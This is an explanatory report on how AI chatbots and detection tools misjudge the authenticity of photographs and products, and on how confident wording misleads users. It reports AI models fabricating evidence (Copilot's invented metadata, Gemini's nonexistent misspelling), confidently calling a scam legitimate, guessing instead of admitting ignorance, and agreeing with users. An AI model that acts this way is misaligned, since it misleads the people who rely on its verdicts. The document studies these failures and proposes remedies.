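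All ten photographs were authentic, so the trial could only reveal false alarms. The sample was also small. A chatbot that wrongly rejects 10% of authentic photographs would have a 65% chance of rejecting at least one of ten. Wrongly rejecting six of ten, however, is clearly a bad result.

Some false alarms rested on false premises. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because its search had not found the picture in reputable media. This reasoning would have been fairly sensible if the search had been thorough. Copilot invented an investigation, including metadata the file did not contain, to support a wrong location and photographer.

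In another case, Grok observed the details correctly but gave too much weight to one of them. It noticed a European number plate and southern European buildings in a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia. It also read "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt, and concluded that the flood was in Venice. Across all 280 queries, only 14 answers gave the right place, date and photographer.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found mostly the opposite error. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim they were checking to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. In 16 of the 33 entries made before Full Fact published its own article, at least one model took something fake or fictional for real, including a video game clip and a scene from a television series. The only false alarm about a picture or video came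 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which called real footage of a market fire AI-generated and did so again after Full Fact published its article.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It also chose claims that needed checking, many of them false, so the models had many more chances to miss a fake than to reject something authentic. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer channel and, in some prompts, links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. Both objections limit what the trial shows about the current consumer apps.

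A chatbot can also give contradictory verdicts on the same item. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a bombed airport got millions of views on X, and users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, about it hundreds of times. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed 312 of the replies. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Its replies also mentioned the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" appearing in the video, which contained neither. Michigan Public's NPR report *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) quotes one reply that the video "likely shows real damage" and another that it was "likely not authentic".

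Before X attached a user-written correction to a video, 31% of Grok's replies about the video said it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Afterwards Grok cited the correction 67 times but still sometimes called the video real. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* describes similar contradictions during a later war with Iran, in Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of people pledging loyalty to a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei.

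Asking a model the same question several times could help with errors of this kind, because only a minority of answers about the airport video were wrong. It would help much less with the hardest pictures in SLED-1400, where most answers were wrong.

### Why the errors change direction

Gemini reportedly called all three lip tints fake, while two other Gemini models called every authentic photograph in SLED-1400 and most of the good fakes real. The results differ partly because the models were different. An early study shows how much the choice of model can matter even when the pictures and the question stay the same.

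In *Can ChatGPT Detect DeepFakes?* (2024), Jia, Lyu and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4V, the model ChatGPT then used to read images, on 1,000 real faces and 2,000 synthetic ones from two generators.

| | Real faces called real | StyleGAN2 faces called fake | Latent Diffusion faces called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 51.2% | 86.5% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 83.3% | 45.1% | 48.2% |

GPT-4V's errors were mostly false alarms, while Gemini 1.0 mostly missed fakes. Yet the two models were about equally good at ranking synthetic faces as more suspicious than real ones, doing so in 75% to 80% of pairs when the researchers averaged repeated answers. They differed mainly in how much evidence they needed before answering "fake".

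The University at Buffalo's press release, *Is ChatGPT the key to stopping deepfakes?* (2024), presents two of these ranking scores, 77.2% and 79.5%, as the share of correct answers. In it, Siwei Lyu says ChatGPT can do "a fairly decent job" with suitable prompts. His assessment was reasonable for 2024, when the ability was new. ChatGPT named plausible clues, such as slightly blurred hair and an abrupt edge between a man and the background, whereas Gemini sometimes pointed out moles that didn't exist. Both models did much worse than the best dedicated detectors on unprocessed pictures.

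GPT-4V's false alarms often involved real but unusual faces, such as a baby or a person with an uncommon hair colour. Blurring, compressing or otherwise altering the synthetic faces raised its detection rate to over 98%. The alterations may have left better clues, but Jia and colleagues altered only the synthetic faces, so GPT-4V might have rejected blurred photographs of real people just as often.

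The wording of the question also matters. Jia and colleagues asked for "synthesis artifacts" and their locations, which invites a search for faults, while the SLED-1400 prompt offered "real", "synthetic" and "unsure" as equal choices. A leading question, like the false warnings in the LADBench test or a request for red flags, may push a model further towards "fake".

The effect of wording on yes-or-no verdicts is less clear. When Jia and colleagues showed GPT-4V synthetic faces, it was right in 97.5% of its answers when asked whether the faces were AI-generated and 94.9% when asked whether they were real. It refused to answer well over half the time in both cases, so the small difference may not mean much.

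The kind of item probably matters most when a model judges by whether it can find a flaw. The best image generators leave few visible flaws, so a model that looks for them answers "real". On authentic packaging, the same model can easily find something odd and answer "fake". GPT-5.1's standard reason for answering "real", that it could see no sign of AI, fits this explanation, as do the human errors with creased receipts. But no study seems to have tested this directly by asking one model the same question about both pictures and products.

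Tan and colleagues suggest that models may also be cautious with pictures because developers train them not to call real photographs fake, and because the training data may contain few pictures from the newest generators. If so, the next version of a model could err in the other direction, and a user would have no way of knowing.

### Dedicated detection tools

Some companies sell tools designed only to estimate whether AI made or altered a picture. Unlike chatbots, these tools usually rely on statistical patterns in the pixels and give a score without an explanation. They also make both kinds of error, flagging some authentic pictures and missing some that AI made or altered.

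In spring 2026, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez tested five AI image detection tools for NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation (*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, 2026). They used 15 authentic news photographs connected with the Iran war and made two edited versions of each with AI. One version had improved lighting and a blurred background. The other changed the photograph's meaning, for example by making a ship appear to sink.

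| | Authentic photographs called AI-generated | Heavily edited versions called AI-generated | Lightly edited versions called AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 80% | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 93% | 80% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 100% | 87% |
| Hive | 0% | 73% | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 33% | 27% |

Together the tools called authentic photographs AI-generated 13.33% of the time, but they differed widely. ScamAI gave the verdict "AI-generated" only twice as often for heavily edited pictures as for authentic ones, while AI or Not gave it 15 times as often. Sightengine raised no false alarms but missed two thirds of the heavy edits, much as the chatbots missed the better fakes in SLED-1400. Hive's 73% is uncertain because NewsGuard's article also says that Hive caught nine of the 15, or 60%. With so few photographs tested, even a tool that raised no false alarms could wrongly flag up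 to 18% of authentic photographs in general use.

The right verdict on the lightly edited pictures isn't obvious, because a camera took the original and AI then changed the light. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that his company's tool counts any trace of AI editing as manipulation, while Sightengine's founder said that its basic version looks for fully generated or heavily edited images. In 35 of the 45 cases, at least one of the five tools disagreed with the others. This may be partly because the tools are designed to detect different degrees of AI editing.

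Such a verdict can do harm. After Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted an authentic video of himself in a café to disprove rumours of his death, X users circulated a result from the detection tool Hive that gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that blurred the background probably caused the error.

Older detectors may err in the other direction when new generators appear, by accepting synthetic pictures as real. Tan and colleagues ran three detectors published between 2020 and 2023 on SLED-1400. The detectors caught 9.2%, 1.2% and none of the synthetic pictures. Because of the detectors' age, the result is weak evidence about current commercial tools, but it shows how quickly a detector can become useless.

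For physical goods, the dedicated tools with the best results have a much narrower task than judging a whole package. *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns* (2026) tested a system that checks finely printed codes, which lose detail when a counterfeiter copies them. When given information about the printer that made the authentic codes, the system rejected all counterfeits, including those of a type missing from its training, and wrongly rejected 2.4% of the authentic codes. With a different representation of the printer, it erred strongly towards "counterfeit", rejecting many authentic codes.

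## Why confident wording makes the errors hard for lay users to catch

Wrong verdicts would do little harm if users could recognise them. A chatbot usually gives its reasons, so a careful user can often check whether the details it cites are there. But many wrong verdicts come from giving too much weight to a detail that is there, and users can rarely check how much weight it deserves.

### What a shopper can check

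Some of Gemini's claims about package A need only the box and the tube to check. Others need more packages, or knowledge that few shoppers have:

| Claim | Wording | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The lip tint is counterfeit | "appears to be" | All of the below, plus the base rate |
| The box misspells an ingredient | Flat | The box |
| The tube has "SOLOTIONS" on it | Flat | The tube |
| The box and tube name different companies | Flat | The box and the tube |
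| Authentic products carry identical contact details | Flat | Authentic packages, old and new |
| Fakes often carry this batch number | "known", "frequently seen" | Several fakes from different sources |
| How strongly each detail suggests a fake | Not stated | Its rates among fakes and authentic items |

Like Grover, Wirecutter's journalist had an authentic product for comparison, a second Rhode lip treatment ordered from the brand's website, and also hired a laboratory to examine the suspect one. A shopper could also order a second tube from Rhode, but would then have an authentic one and no longer need the doubtful one.

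Checking a detail can make a false alarm more convincing. Suppose a chatbot calls an authentic box fake because of a real typo. The owner looks, finds the typo and feels that this confirms the verdict. But the owner of a fake with the same typo would have found it too, so the check shows only that the model read the label correctly. Buyers of the *Wicked* dolls could have confirmed that the web address was misprinted, but the dolls were authentic.

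When a chatbot misses a fake, the user has even less evidence of the error. If the chatbot calls a picture real because it has no visible signs of AI, a user who can't see any either has no reason to object.

### True details next to false ones

In Gemini's answer on package A, "appears" softened only the verdict. The same sentence cited "several prominent typographical errors" as fact. Two of these were minor, an exclamation mark in an ingredients list and a missing space, and the third was a misspelling that wasn't there.

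The model also hedged the wrong claim. It used "appears" for its verdict, which was right, but its unhedged claims included a false report of a misspelling and a general rule with little support. A shopper who relied on the wording to judge what was doubtful would have doubted the verdict and trusted the reasons. "Appears" is also too vague to help much, since it could mean a probability of 60% or 99%.

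True details make the false ones more believable. Suppose a shopper checks the misspelt ingredient, the missing space and the two company names, and finds all three as described. If the shopper began by treating every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next claim is true at (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 80%. That is a fair estimate for another claim about the label, and it happens to match Gemini's record of four true observations out of five. But it is too simple to apply to the rule about authentic products, because someone can read one label correctly without knowing what other labels look like.

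Even an expert can fail to judge an observation separately from a general rule. Grover rated the false and true halves of the sentence about the tube's typos separately, but he gave a single tick to the passage on the company names, which contained both a correct observation and the general rule.

### Stated confidence and the share of right answers

A chatbot could state its confidence as a number instead of writing "appears", but the number would help only if it were calibrated. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that prove right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

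Suppose a chatbot gives 100 verdicts on cosmetics, each with a stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The chatbot is overconfident by 20 points when it states 90% confidence and well calibrated when it states 60%. It states 90% for six in ten verdicts and 60% for the rest, so its average gap is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

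A useful confidence figure has to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A tool that gave the verdict "fake, 68% sure" for each of the 34 products in the Which? test would have been almost perfectly calibrated, because 23 of them were likely fakes, but it wouldn't have helped a shopper work out which ones. It would also have been badly calibrated on the Amazon purchases alone, where likely fakes were in the minority.

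### What people conclude from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can judge a model's reliability from its text. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini answered exam or trivia questions and explained their answers, and 301 people estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Chatbots don't normally display these probabilities.

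People consistently overestimated the models' accuracy, with a calibration error of about 29 points in the experiments with GPT-3.5. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

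The overestimates would probably be smaller in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right. Knowing more about a subject didn't seem to help people judge the answers, since those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did about as badly as everyone else.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which in turn made them more confident than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Grover's request for "other red flags" would lengthen the explanation, which could make a shopper surer of the verdict even if the additions were worthless.

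The same experiment varied how sure the explanations sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right improved noticeably. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because people who recognised a doubtful answer rarely knew the right one. A shopper has an easier task than someone taking a quiz, because they can leave a doubtful tube on the shelf without finding out whether it is fake.

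### Why models sound sure

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the problem on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer will average 0.6 points by guessing and none by admitting doubt, and even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore also train them to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

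Their remedy is to state a confidence target in the instructions and subtract points for wrong answers. If the target is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. At a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from guessing and would do better to answer "I don't know".

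Models are especially likely to guess about facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also show mathematically that if, say, 20% of such facts appear only once in the training data, a well-calibrated model that has had only its initial training will get at least roughly 20% of them wrong. The batch numbers and regulatory addresses of lip tints follow no pattern either, and few people write about them. A model's statement about them may well be a guess, even if it sounds as definite as its statement of the brand's name.

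Training on people's preferences also encourages confident wording. Developers often have people compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that they also prefer answers that agree with them. Someone who already suspects a fake may therefore get a confident answer that agrees with them.

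Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training with rewards) but matched it less closely afterwards, which suggests that the later stages of training play a part. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely next words are ones that support it. Both explanations could be true, but it is unclear how much each contributes.

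### How recent models handle what they don't know

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2023 research in which models of the time stated an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were.

Recent models differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The rest are refusals and partial answers. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the original version of the test was 88% and GPT-5.1's was 81%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* gives 91% for Gemini 3 Flash. Two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, now score 4%. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October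 2026, so the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change can't plausibly explain such a large fall.

Grover's model was probably in between. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a rate of 61% according to Search Engine World's *Gemini 3.5 Flash fast answers are not the same as honest answers*. The two models also had the same overall score in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), but they may not admit ignorance equally often.

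The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, although The Decoder interprets a high rate as a sign of overconfidence. A model that answered 100 questions with 90% confidence and got 90 right would be perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because all ten of its failures were wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its score of 67 seems to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which would mean that it answers about 12% incorrectly and has a hallucination rate above 50%.

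A low rate still helps someone with an obscure question about a batch number, since the model is more likely to admit that it doesn't know. This may not carry over to verdicts on photographs, because the test consists of factual questions. A model that recognises it has never come across a batch number may still fail to notice that it has given a typo too much weight.

### A warning on every answer

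The clearest case of potential harm from a confident verdict comes from *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, an article by the New Zealand consumer organisation Consumer NZ. The writer's partner received an email warning of malware on her Android phone. The writer uses an Apple phone and didn't know what Android's security notices look like, so they searched for the sender's address. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, called it "a legitimate sender address for security alerts from Google related to Android devices" and advised them to review such alerts and take appropriate action.

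The email was a scam. Installing the software it offered was the obvious next step and would have exposed the partner's personal and possibly financial information. The writer knew that AI Overviews had a reputation for mistakes, so they asked Google's media office, which quickly confirmed that the address wasn't Google's. The writer points out that most people can't do this. Google told Consumer NZ that the vast majority of its AI Overviews are helpful and factual, and that people can follow the links to learn more.

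This was a text search, so the error did not come from misreading a photograph. But the writer had no authentic Android alert to compare, just as a shopper with a single lip tint has no authentic one to check it against. Even a correct statement about the sender's address would not have shown whether the alert was authentic, because scammers can forge that address.

Small print at the bottom of the AI Overview warned that AI responses may include mistakes. A warning that appears under every answer, right or wrong, has a likelihood ratio of 1, by the reasoning used for typos. It may make people more careful in general, but it can't help them decide which answer to doubt. The same is true of a chatbot that hedges everything it writes.

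### What hedges do to readers

Readers respond to hedges when only some answers have them. In a simulated trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Reliance also differed widely between similar phrases, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be noise.

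In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used harder questions and let people look things up. They asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also got an answer from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some of them, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge that was either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

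| | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges clearly helped, but even under a hedging policy, people who got a wrong answer did much worse than people who got no AI answer. The effect of impersonal hedges on overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Both kinds included "it seems", so Gemini's "appears" on its own is a weaker hedge than any that Kim and colleagues tested.

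Random hedges helped even though they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, probably because the AI was wrong half the time, so any increase in caution was useful. With a more accurate AI, they would do less good and might do harm. Hedges also have a drawback for the developer, since people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. One complained that its non-committal answers made it hard to trust.

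Newer experiments suggest that the placement of a hedge matters more than its presence. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged exactly the 36 statements that an AI had got wrong. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. No real system can identify all its errors in advance, so the researchers also tried hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. People then accepted the errors left unhedged slightly more often, 62% of the time instead of 56%. That difference may be chance, but it makes sense because once some statements carry a hedge, a statement without one, like "SOLOTIONS", looks safer.

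An obvious improvement would be to give each reason its own confidence figure. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tried this with 192 people and difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI text, but some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the argument, some saw shading on individual words, and a control group saw no scores.

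None of the displays made people more accurate. People who saw a score for each step clicked the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and did fewer web searches. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that a clear display of the steps makes people feel they can judge an answer without looking elsewhere. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, and models of that kind are often overconfident, so more accurate scores might have worked better. But a chatbot that put "95%" beside its rule about authentic products could easily discourage a shopper from checking the rule against an authentic product.

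### Whether listed reasons help

Giving reasons arguably makes a model's errors easier to catch. Grover could discover that Gemini's "SOLOTIONS" claim was false because the model gave the word and its location. If it had only answered "fake", he would have had nothing specific to check.

An AI's explanations seem to persuade most people more than they help them judge its answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an AI's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong, and made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. People may also stay confident when they are wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with help from a model's explanations or from retrieved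 passages were on average more than 60% confident in their wrong judgements.

A contradiction within the explanation was one of two features that reduced reliance on wrong answers in the 2025 experiment. A lay reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. Gemini's case against package A had no contradictions, even though part of it was false.

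The other was a link to a source. A link to the brand's current packaging would have let a shopper check the rule about contact details, which they couldn't do with the tube alone. But a link helps only if people open it and read the source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews several such experiments, notes that citations can increase trust even when the source barely supports the answer.

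## Arrangements that make discrepancy finding useful

Sometimes a discrepancy is enough to show that something in a product listing is wrong, even to someone who doesn't know what the authentic product looks like. The Federal Trade Commission's *Misleading Made in USA Representations by Third-Party Sellers* (2025), a letter from the US consumer protection agency to Amazon, mentions a listing for hats whose seller named both the USA and China as the country of origin. The agency's parallel letter to Walmart mentions a flag sold as "100% Made in USA" but listed as "imported" in its specifications. US rules allow an unqualified "Made in USA" claim only if "all or virtually all" of the product is American.

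Amazon's and Walmart's AI shopping assistants, Alexa for Shopping and Sparky, can also detect conflicting origin claims, according to the Columbia Law School report *Made in America, Hidden by AI* (Meyer and Harris, 2026). Meyer and Harris looked for listings that claim "Made in USA" but give another country, or "imported", as the origin. They concluded that both companies have the technology to detect and flag such conflicts, which appear to be common on both sites. *Walmart and Amazon's AI Chatbots Can Spot 'Made in USA' Fraud* (Adams, 2026), an article from an advocacy group for American manufacturers, quotes the report as finding "dozens" of mislabelled products, a number limited only by the researchers' time. This count doesn't give a detection rate, because it doesn't show how many conflicts the assistants would miss or how often they would report one in a consistent listing.

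This task doesn't require the assistant to infer a verdict from a clue, because an accurate listing can't contain both statements. The rate of such conflicts among accurate listings is zero, so if the assistant has read the listing correctly, the likelihood ratio has no upper limit and the base rate doesn't matter. The shopper can check the answer by reading two lines. The box and tube in Grover's package A also name different companies, but an authentic box and tube might too while a brand changes its representative. Gemini could therefore fully answer "Do the box and the tube name the same company?", but the mismatch is only one clue to whether the product is authentic.

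But the conflict doesn't show which statement is false or whether anyone meant to deceive, since an American manufacturer could have chosen "imported" from a menu by mistake. And comparing the statements won't catch a false claim if the seller writes "USA" in both places. The letter to Amazon also mentions a Hong Kong seller who advertised a storage plug as American-made. The seller's location is only a clue, because a Hong Kong company can resell American goods.

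Sparky again had to rely on clues when the Wall Street Journal's Leadership Institute asked it to assess the "Made in USA" claims of products in a shopping cart. PPC Land reports that it first declined, then ranked the same products from "high confidence" to "likely not U.S. made" after the request was reworded. It based its assessments on product titles, brand reputation and what is normal for the category, and said it couldn't verify them with certainty.

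Meyer and Harris also report that both assistants described the failure to flag false claims as a business decision. A chatbot's account of its owner's motives is weak evidence, and Amazon denies intentionally withholding information about origin. Rewording a question produced better evidence. Alexa said it had no access to the information when researchers asked for products "made in the USA", but produced a list when they asked for products "in the USA".

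### An authentic item next to the doubtful one

A chatbot judging a single lip tint can only compare it with what it has learned about the brand. A photograph of a genuine one gives it something definite to compare it with. Wirecutter's journalist put a Rhode lip treatment from an Amazon seller next to one from the brand's website. The Amazon tube was about a quarter of an inch longer, which nobody would have noticed by looking at that tube alone. It also felt lighter and was a slightly different shade, and the wording and ink differed. It looked slightly swollen too, which the journalist might have missed if a chemist hadn't pointed it out.

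Most of these differences would show in a photograph of both tubes, although the weight wouldn't. For the text, a model could transcribe each label separately, and ordinary software could then list every character that differs. That comparison doesn't depend on a general rule the model has made up, such as "authentic products carry identical contact details". Moving the lamp and retaking each picture would expose errors like "SOLOTIONS", because the glare would fall on a different part of the label. If the model silently corrects misspellings as it transcribes, the comparison would still miss some of them.

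In the test of malaria medicines in Ghana, physical specimens eliminated the false alarms that pictures had caused. The examiners in that test were people, so it is an inference that AI models would benefit similarly. A chatbot also sees the specimen only as a picture, though one taken with the same camera and in the same light as the item being checked.

A single specimen can't show how much authentic items vary. Wirecutter bought a Drunk Elephant cream on eBay in a 30-millilitre container, a size the journalist couldn't find for sale on the brand's website. A chatbot could easily have flagged the size as suspicious, but the brand then included the same size as a free gift with a larger order. The eBay cream was still suspicious because it was yellower and shinier than the gift.

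Several genuine tubes from different batches and countries would show which differences are normal. A retailer or customs office can collect them, but someone buying their first lip tint can't. Pictures on the brand's website are a poor substitute because they seldom show the back of the tube and may show an older design.

### Questions that look in both directions

A shopper can ask "Which details match an authentic product, which differ, and which can't you see?" instead of "Are there any other red flags?" The answer should include the normal details, which can outweigh a few odd ones but are left out of a list of red flags. The question also lets the model say that it can't see a detail. A model that has to choose between "present" and "absent" will guess about anything that is out of focus.

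An answer that lists signs of authenticity in one column and signs of forgery in another can still mislead a reader who just counts the entries. Nearly every fake has the right brand name in roughly the right colours. Such details have likelihood ratios close to 1, so they barely help to tell real from fake, and a model can list any number of them. Five of them don't offset the name of a manufacturer that doesn't exist.

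It also helps to write the list of details before anyone photographs the item. If the model chooses what to mention after seeing the item, it is more likely to mention odd-looking details than ordinary ones, even when the question is neutral. With a fixed list, the model has to report on every detail, whether it looks odd or ordinary.

### A fixed rule to do the weighing

With a fixed list, the model also doesn't have to weigh the evidence itself. It can answer set questions about the photographs, and a formula can turn its answers into a score. Dawes found that experts select information better than they combine it, which suggests this division of work.

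To fit the formula, someone has to collect items of known origin, photograph them in the same way, have the same model answer the same questions about each, and count the answers. The counts allow for the model's mistakes. If the model reports a misspelling on 5% of authentic tubes, that figure includes both tubes with a real typo and tubes where it misread glare, and nobody needs to separate the two. If the model often fails to notice that ridges are missing, "ridges present" will be common among fakes too, and the formula will give that answer little weight.

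Suppose a laboratory has done this with 200 fake and 200 authentic lip tints. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| What the model reports | Fakes | Authentic tubes | Ratio if reported | Ratio if not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one misspelling | 120 | 10 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Different companies on box and tube | 80 | 4 | 20 | 0.61 |
| No ridges between the batch digits | 140 | 20 | 7 | 0.33 |
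| Print colour unlike the reference specimen | 100 | 50 | 2 | 0.67 |

The first row treats any number of typos as one observation, because a single bad scan can cause several.

On one tube, the model reports only a misspelling. The misspelling multiplies the odds of a fake by 12, but the three normal answers lower them, so the combined ratio is 12 × 0.61 × 0.33 × 0.67, or about 1.6. A second tube resembles package A. It has a misspelling, two company names and no ridges, but the print is the right colour, so its ratio is 12 × 20 × 7 × 0.67, or about 1,100.

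| | Ratio | Chance of a fake at a 2% base rate | Chance of a fake at a 67% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tube, counting only the misspelling | 12 | 20% | 96% |
| First tube, counting all four answers | 1.6 | 3% | 77% |
| Second tube, counting all four answers | 1,100 | 96% | over 99.9% |

A model that takes any typo as proof would call both tubes fake. The formula shows that the first is barely more likely to be fake than it was before the inspection.

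Even 400 tubes leave the ratios uncertain. Four of the 200 authentic tubes named different companies, so by the usual 95% standard the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, and the ratio of 20 could be anywhere from about 8 to 70. If none of the 200 had named different companies, the formula would make a single mismatch absolute proof. Statisticians usually add a small amount to every count to avoid this.

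Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent, but a bad scan could cause both a misspelling and the wrong print colour. The laboratory should therefore test the formula on tubes of known origin that it didn't use for fitting, and count how many of the high-scoring ones are fake. If the scores are too extreme, it can shrink them.

A fixed rule can't use unexpected evidence. None of the four questions covers the recurring number 112505 or the name of a nonexistent manufacturer, and either could be stronger evidence than the four answers combined. It would be sensible to have the model report unexpected details separately for a person to check, instead of adding them to the score. The rule also goes out of date when the brand redesigns its box or the counterfeiters correct theirs. A brand, a marketplace or a laboratory would have to do all this work, and shoppers could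 only use the result.

### When to answer "cannot tell"

At the higher base rate, the first tube has a 77% chance of being fake, so "fake" would be wrong nearly a quarter of the time and "authentic" far more often. A third answer is better here, and when to give it depends on how harmful each possible error would be.

Suppose that accepting a fake means a loss of 20 units, rejecting an authentic tube a loss of 10, and answering "cannot tell" a loss of 1, for the trouble of returning the tube and buying it elsewhere. If *p* is the probability of a fake, the average loss is 20*p* for "authentic" and 10(1 − *p*) for "fake". The answer with the smallest average loss is then "authentic" when *p* is below 5%, "fake" when *p* is above 90%, and "cannot tell" in between. The first tube would get "authentic" at the 2% base rate and "cannot tell" at 67%. The second would get "fake" at both.

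Giving a chatbot the option to answer "unsure" may achieve little. The models in the test with 1,400 pictures had that option, yet they called nearly all the pictures from the hardest generator real. Common training tests also reward guessing over expressing doubt. A threshold set in the formula, outside the model, doesn't depend on the model answering "unsure".

However, abstaining makes a tool's record harder to judge. A tool can avoid every error by never giving a verdict, or make few errors by giving verdicts only on crude fakes. A fair test has to report both how many items got no verdict and the errors on the rest.

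### What a forensic examiner leaves to the court

Forensic examiners often report the strength of their findings without giving a verdict. In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline on how to do this, which it calls evaluative reporting. The examiner sets out at least two competing propositions, typically one from each side of the case, and considers how probable the findings would be if each were true. The report gives the ratio of these probabilities, in numbers or words.

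For the second lip tint, the propositions could be that Rhode made the tube and that a counterfeiter did. The report would state that the findings are about 1,100 times as probable if a counterfeiter made it as if Rhode did. The guideline gives an example of a verbal scale in which ratios from 2 to 10 count as weak support, 10 to 100 as moderate, 100 to 1,000 as moderately strong and 1,000 to 10,000 as strong. On this scale, the findings for the second tube strongly support a counterfeit, while the first tube's ratio of 1.6 is below the range for weak support.

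The examiner reports only the ratio and leaves the court to judge how likely the tube is to be fake, because that also depends on the seller, the price and everything else in the case. In the example, the first tube's chance of being fake was 3% or 77% depending on where it came from, while the ratio was 1.6 both times. A chatbot that sees only six photographs is in the examiner's position. It could honestly report a ratio if it had the data to estimate one, but it has no sound basis for the verdict that shoppers ask it for.

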